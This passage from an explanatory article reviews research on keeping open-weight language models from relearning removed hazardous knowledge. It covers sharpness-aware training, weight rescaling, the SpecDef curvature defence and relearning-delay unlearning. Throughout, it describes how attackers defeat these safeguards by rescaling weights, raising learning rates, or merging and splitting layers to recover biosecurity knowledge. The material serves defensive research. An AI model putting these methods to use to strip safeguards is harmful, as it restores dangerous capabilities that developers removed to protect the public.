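SAM trains a model so that small changes to the weights don't bring the knowledge back, but rescaling the weights changes how much a small change affects the output. Raising one weight of the third model in the table by 0.09 increases its output from 0.1 to 1, while raising both weights of the first model by 0.09 increases its output only to about 0.17. A developer who measures low sharpness therefore learns something about the published weights, but much less about what an attacker could do after rescaling them.

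Researchers who study how well networks perform on new data have tried to fix the problem with measures such as adaptive sharpness, which give every rescaled version the same value. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) still found that sharpness was a poor guide to that performance. For tamper resistance, such measures also cannot predict how fast a particular version will relearn, because the rescaled versions share one value but relearn at different speeds under ordinary gradient descent.

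In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether rescaling defeats existing defences in practice. They applied a mild rescaling to several 8-billion-parameter Llama models, then counted the fine-tuning steps each needed to score 60% on the WMDP biosecurity questions.

| Defence | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| NPO + SAM | 41% after 510 steps | about 70 steps |
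| NPO | 55% after 510 steps | about 73 steps |
| RMU | 57% after 510 steps | about 23 steps |
| TAR | 30% after 510 steps | 51% on average; at least one run broke the model |
| None | 100 steps | 20 steps |

The undefended model also relearned five times as fast, so the rescaling helps fine-tuning in general rather than specifically reversing SAM. Raising the learning rate did nearly as much. In a separate set of runs without rescaling, a learning rate five times the lowest one tested brought NPO with SAM to the target in about 73 steps, and ordinary NPO in about 66. At the four higher rates, SAM delayed recovery by at most 17 steps on average. Flatness can still slow an attacker careless enough to fine-tune the published weights without rescaling them and at a low learning rate.

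### No information, and recovery in one step

If flatness can't guarantee slow relearning, perhaps the absence of information can. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, published in October, prove that it can't. They define recovery time as the number of steps an attack needs to bring the loss down to a chosen level, ε:

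τ(θ; A) = the smallest t for which E[L(θ_t)] ≤ ε

Here θ is the released model and θ_t is the model after t steps. The attack A includes the optimiser, the learning rate and the choice of weights to train. A certificate of tamper resistance would be a formula B that takes a measurement γ(θ) of the released model and returns a minimum number of steps that any attack in an agreed class needs to succeed.

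The measurement they consider is mutual information, which Deeb and Roger used to define removal. Rescaling is reversible, so the weights reveal exactly as much about the training data afterwards as they did before. The certificate must then give the same number for every rescaled version, and that number has to be true of the fastest:

B(γ(θ)) ≤ the smallest τ among all rescaled versions of θ

If one version of a model takes 10,000 steps to relearn and another takes 100, the certificate can promise at most 100.

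Relearning can be fast even when the information is gone, as a tiny model shows. Its input x is either 1 or −1, the right answer is x, and its output is a · x, with a = 0. The output is always zero, so it carries no information about the answer, and a developer could arrive at this model without training on the task. The attacker's loss is ½(a − 1)², and one gradient step at a learning rate of 1 moves a from 0 to 1, which solves the task. A certificate based on mutual information alone therefore cannot guarantee that relearning takes more than one step.

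Slow relearning is equally poor evidence that knowledge is absent. Adding a second weight to the model makes its output a · b · x. With weights (0, 1), it again recovers in one step. With (0, 0), both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights. Yet both models output zero for every input, and neither holds any information about the task.

A model can also keep all the information about an example and still be slow to relearn it. In another of Rosati and colleagues' examples, a single weight starts at zero and trains once on a harmful example whose label is 1 or −1, then on safe examples that pull the weight back towards zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 50 safe examples, the weight ends at about 0.0005 or −0.0005, and its sign still gives the label. Fine-tuning at the same rate then takes 19 steps to bring the loss down to 0.01, the same number as for a model that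 never saw the harmful example.

Something similar happened in BERT-Tiny, a small language model, after Rosati and colleagues made it unlearn how to distinguish two of four news topics. The unlearned model took an average of 252 steps to relearn this, while a copy that had never learned to sort news took 75. Unlearning had therefore left the model slower to learn the topics than if it had never been taught them. The comparison is rough, because the untaught copy was also poor at the other two topics. Rescaling one unlearned copy cut its recovery from 280 steps to 25. Both figures come from the best of three learning rates, which was the highest in each case, so an even higher rate might have helped the copy catch up without rescaling.

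These results concern only the number of training steps needed for relearning. The one-step model recovers so quickly because its task is a simple rule, which a single example can teach. Much hazardous knowledge consists of separate facts that can't be derived from a rule. If neither the weights nor the attacker's texts carry any information about a fact, no amount of training or rescaling will produce it. Complete removal would therefore still force an attacker to find the data, even though it wouldn't guarantee that training on that data takes long.

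Deeb and Roger's held-out-facts test remains valid for the same reason, since rescaling cannot add facts that the weights never held. But a model may fail to recover the facts just because the attack trained slowly on that version of the weights.

### Rescaling the Deep Ignorance models

Rosati and colleagues also tested two of O'Brien and colleagues' language models, the unfiltered one and the one with the strong filter. They used 1,173 of the 1,273 WMDP biosecurity questions for training and the other 100 for testing, and fine-tuned every weight for 293 updates of four questions each. They ran each attack three times, each time with the questions in a different order. In some runs, they rescaled the query and key weights before fine-tuning, which takes one pass through those weights and needs no data.

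| Model | Scaling | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Median updates to 60% training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Original | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | Original | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | Faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | Slower | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

After rescaling, the filtered model learned its training questions as well as the unfiltered one did. In the last row, the slowed unfiltered model had seen all the biology documents and gave the same answers as before, yet it relearned more slowly than the filtered model in its original form. An evaluator with only the relearning curves might have mistaken the unfiltered model for the filtered one.

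Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" once parameterisation is taken into account, but their data do not establish this. By their own argument, a fair comparison would use the fastest version of each model, but they ran the unfiltered model only at its original scaling and at one that slowed it down. A faster scaling might have restored its lead over the filtered model.

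Some of the filter's effect also remains in the held-out scores. Rescaling narrowed the gap between the two models by about 60%, from 14.7 points to 6. The remaining gap is six of the 100 test questions, so it could be due to chance, and so could part of the improvement. Some of what the models learned may not have been biology, since always choosing the longest answer scores about as well on the full benchmark as the filtered model did before rescaling.

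Using a single learning rate for all four conditions makes the comparison even harder to interpret. In another experiment, Rosati and colleagues put a new output layer on a frozen language model and varied a scale factor, s, inside it. Every version gave identical outputs before the attack, but recovery took 1 step with s = 1 and about 306 with s = 0.02. Dividing the learning rate by s² removed the difference exactly. Some of the filtered model's gain may have come from moving closer to a learning rate that suited it, although rescaling only the attention layers of a full model is not equivalent to changing one learning rate. In the tests from *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, the same filtered model reached 47.6% on WMDP after 510 steps at one learning rate and 61.8% after about 126 steps at a rate three times as high.

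The attack was also quite unlike those O'Brien and colleagues based their claims on, which trained models on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps. Rosati and colleagues did not use rescaled weights to repeat the fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles, which had given the best evidence that knowledge was missing. Elsewhere they conclude more carefully that there is a limit to what information removal can certify by itself, and they accept that filtering and unlearning can still slow an attack.

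### Curvature that makes fine-tuning fail

A developer can also use rescaling as a defence by choosing a version of the model that is very hard to train. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, published in February, calls this convergence-rate control. In the valley used earlier to explain TAR, each step multiplies the attacker's distance from the bottom by 1 − ηk, where η is the learning rate and k is the curvature. If ηk is greater than 2, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last, and training diverges. The most sharply curved direction therefore limits the learning rate for all the others.

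Suppose the missing knowledge lies along a direction with curvature 1, and another direction has curvature 1,000,000. The learning rate must then stay below 0.000002. At half that rate, the attacker needs about 690,000 steps to get halfway to the goal.

SAM lowers curvature to slow an attacker, and this approach raises it. The two conflict less than they seem to, because gradient descent is slowed by a high ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, called the condition number. An attacker can take larger steps if the loss is flat in every direction, but larger steps will break the model if the loss is flat in the direction the attacker needs and very steep in another. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) had already built a defence on this ratio in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*. They train a model to be hard to fine-tune on harmful tasks but still easy to fine-tune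 on others, though their theory covers only linear models.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* describes spectral deformation (SpecDef), a method that needs no training. In a few layers, it multiplies the largest singular values, which measure how far a layer can stretch its input, by a factor such as 10,000. It then inserts a compensating layer next to each altered layer so that the model's outputs stay the same. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds.

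Without SpecDef, an unlearned 8-billion-parameter Llama model relearned the WMDP biosecurity questions in about 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef at a factor of 10,000, fine-tuning broke the model in every run at all five learning rates. None of the ten older defences withstood fine-tuning across the same range. Scores on general tests changed by at most one point, even with a SpecDef factor of one billion. Three optimisers designed to cope better with uneven curvature also failed once the factor was high enough. At low factors, SpecDef speeds up relearning because it makes the gradients larger without making training unstable. The rescaling that sped up the attack on NPO with SAM was SpecDef with a factor of 10.

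SpecDef blocks harmful and harmless fine-tuning alike, which removes one of the main reasons for publishing weights. It is also easy to undo. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who recognises the compensating layers can merge them back into the layers they compensate for.

A developer might try to hide the change better, but a theorem in the same paper limits what this could achieve. Anyone with the weights can replace one layer by k layers that together do the same thing. If the original stretched its input by at most M, each of the new ones needs to stretch it by only

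M^(1/k)

An attacker can replace a layer with M = 1,000,000 with two layers of M = 1,000 each, or three of M = 100 each. Suppose the attacker can train a model whose layers stretch by up to 1,000. Each time the developer multiplies M by another 1,000, the attacker needs only one more layer for each original layer. The number of layers the attacker needs therefore grows only logarithmically with M.

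In a test on one protected layer with a factor of one billion, adding three layers let the model reach 61% on WMDP in 30 steps. The attack required more compute when the whole model was protected. With a factor of 10 million, the attacker had to expand a model from 360 million parameters to about 5 billion before it would train, and each step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. A similar increase in a very large model would prevent some people from carrying out the attack, unless they found a way to merge the layers.

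The theorem assumes bounded inputs and activation functions that do not amplify signals much, both mild conditions for standard networks. Rosati and colleagues conclude that no method of this kind can guarantee security against a capable attacker, though such methods could prevent people from removing safeguards by accident. The theorem does not apply directly to data filtering, because splitting layers cannot give a model facts it never learned.

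### Training for slow recovery

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, try to make recovery time itself the aim of unlearning. Their measure, published in April, is the area between a model's relearning curve and the lowest error it can reach:

RCD = ∫ [E(t) − E*] dt

E(t) is the error on the forget set after relearning for time t, and E* is the error when relearning is complete. In practice, the score is the sum of E(t) − E* over a fixed number of steps. A model scores highly if its error starts large, falls slowly, or both.

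For a convex loss, which has a single valley, they prove that

RCD ≤ κ · (L_unlearned − L*)

where κ is the condition number and the bracket is how far the loss has to fall. The reason is that gradient descent with a suitable learning rate removes at least a fraction 1/κ of the remaining excess loss at each step. If it removes exactly that much, the excess losses form a geometric series that adds up to κ times the first one.

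The bound suggests two ways to slow relearning, which are to raise the loss on the forget set and to raise the condition number. Tran and Woo use gradient ascent for the first. For the second, they move the weights a little way back towards a random starting point at every step, on the assumption that untrained networks have high condition numbers:

θ ← αθ + (1 − α)N − η∇L_retain + cη∇L_forget

N is fresh random noise, α is slightly below 1, and c sets the strength of the gradient ascent. The method resembles UNDO, but it spreads the damage over many small steps and repairs it with the retain set instead of with distillation.

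The theory supports the method only loosely. The proof assumes that the loss is convex, which is not true of large neural networks, and that relearning always ends at the best possible weights. The inequality also gives an upper limit on the delay, whereas a defence would need a lower limit. Raising the right-hand side therefore allows slower relearning without causing it.

On image classifiers attacked with plain gradient descent, the method combined long delays with accuracy close to that of a retrained network. Tran and Woo also added it to two existing ways of removing nudity from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and measured relearning with Adam, an adaptive optimiser. There, the full method made the models relearn slightly faster, lowering the delay from 538 to 517 in one case and from 530 to 507 in the other. They attribute this to Adam. They did not test language models, which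 people usually fine-tune with Adam or a close variant.

The measure depends on the speed of one particular attack, so rescaling the weights also changes it. A developer could raise a model's score that way without removing any knowledge, and an attacker could lower it again before training.
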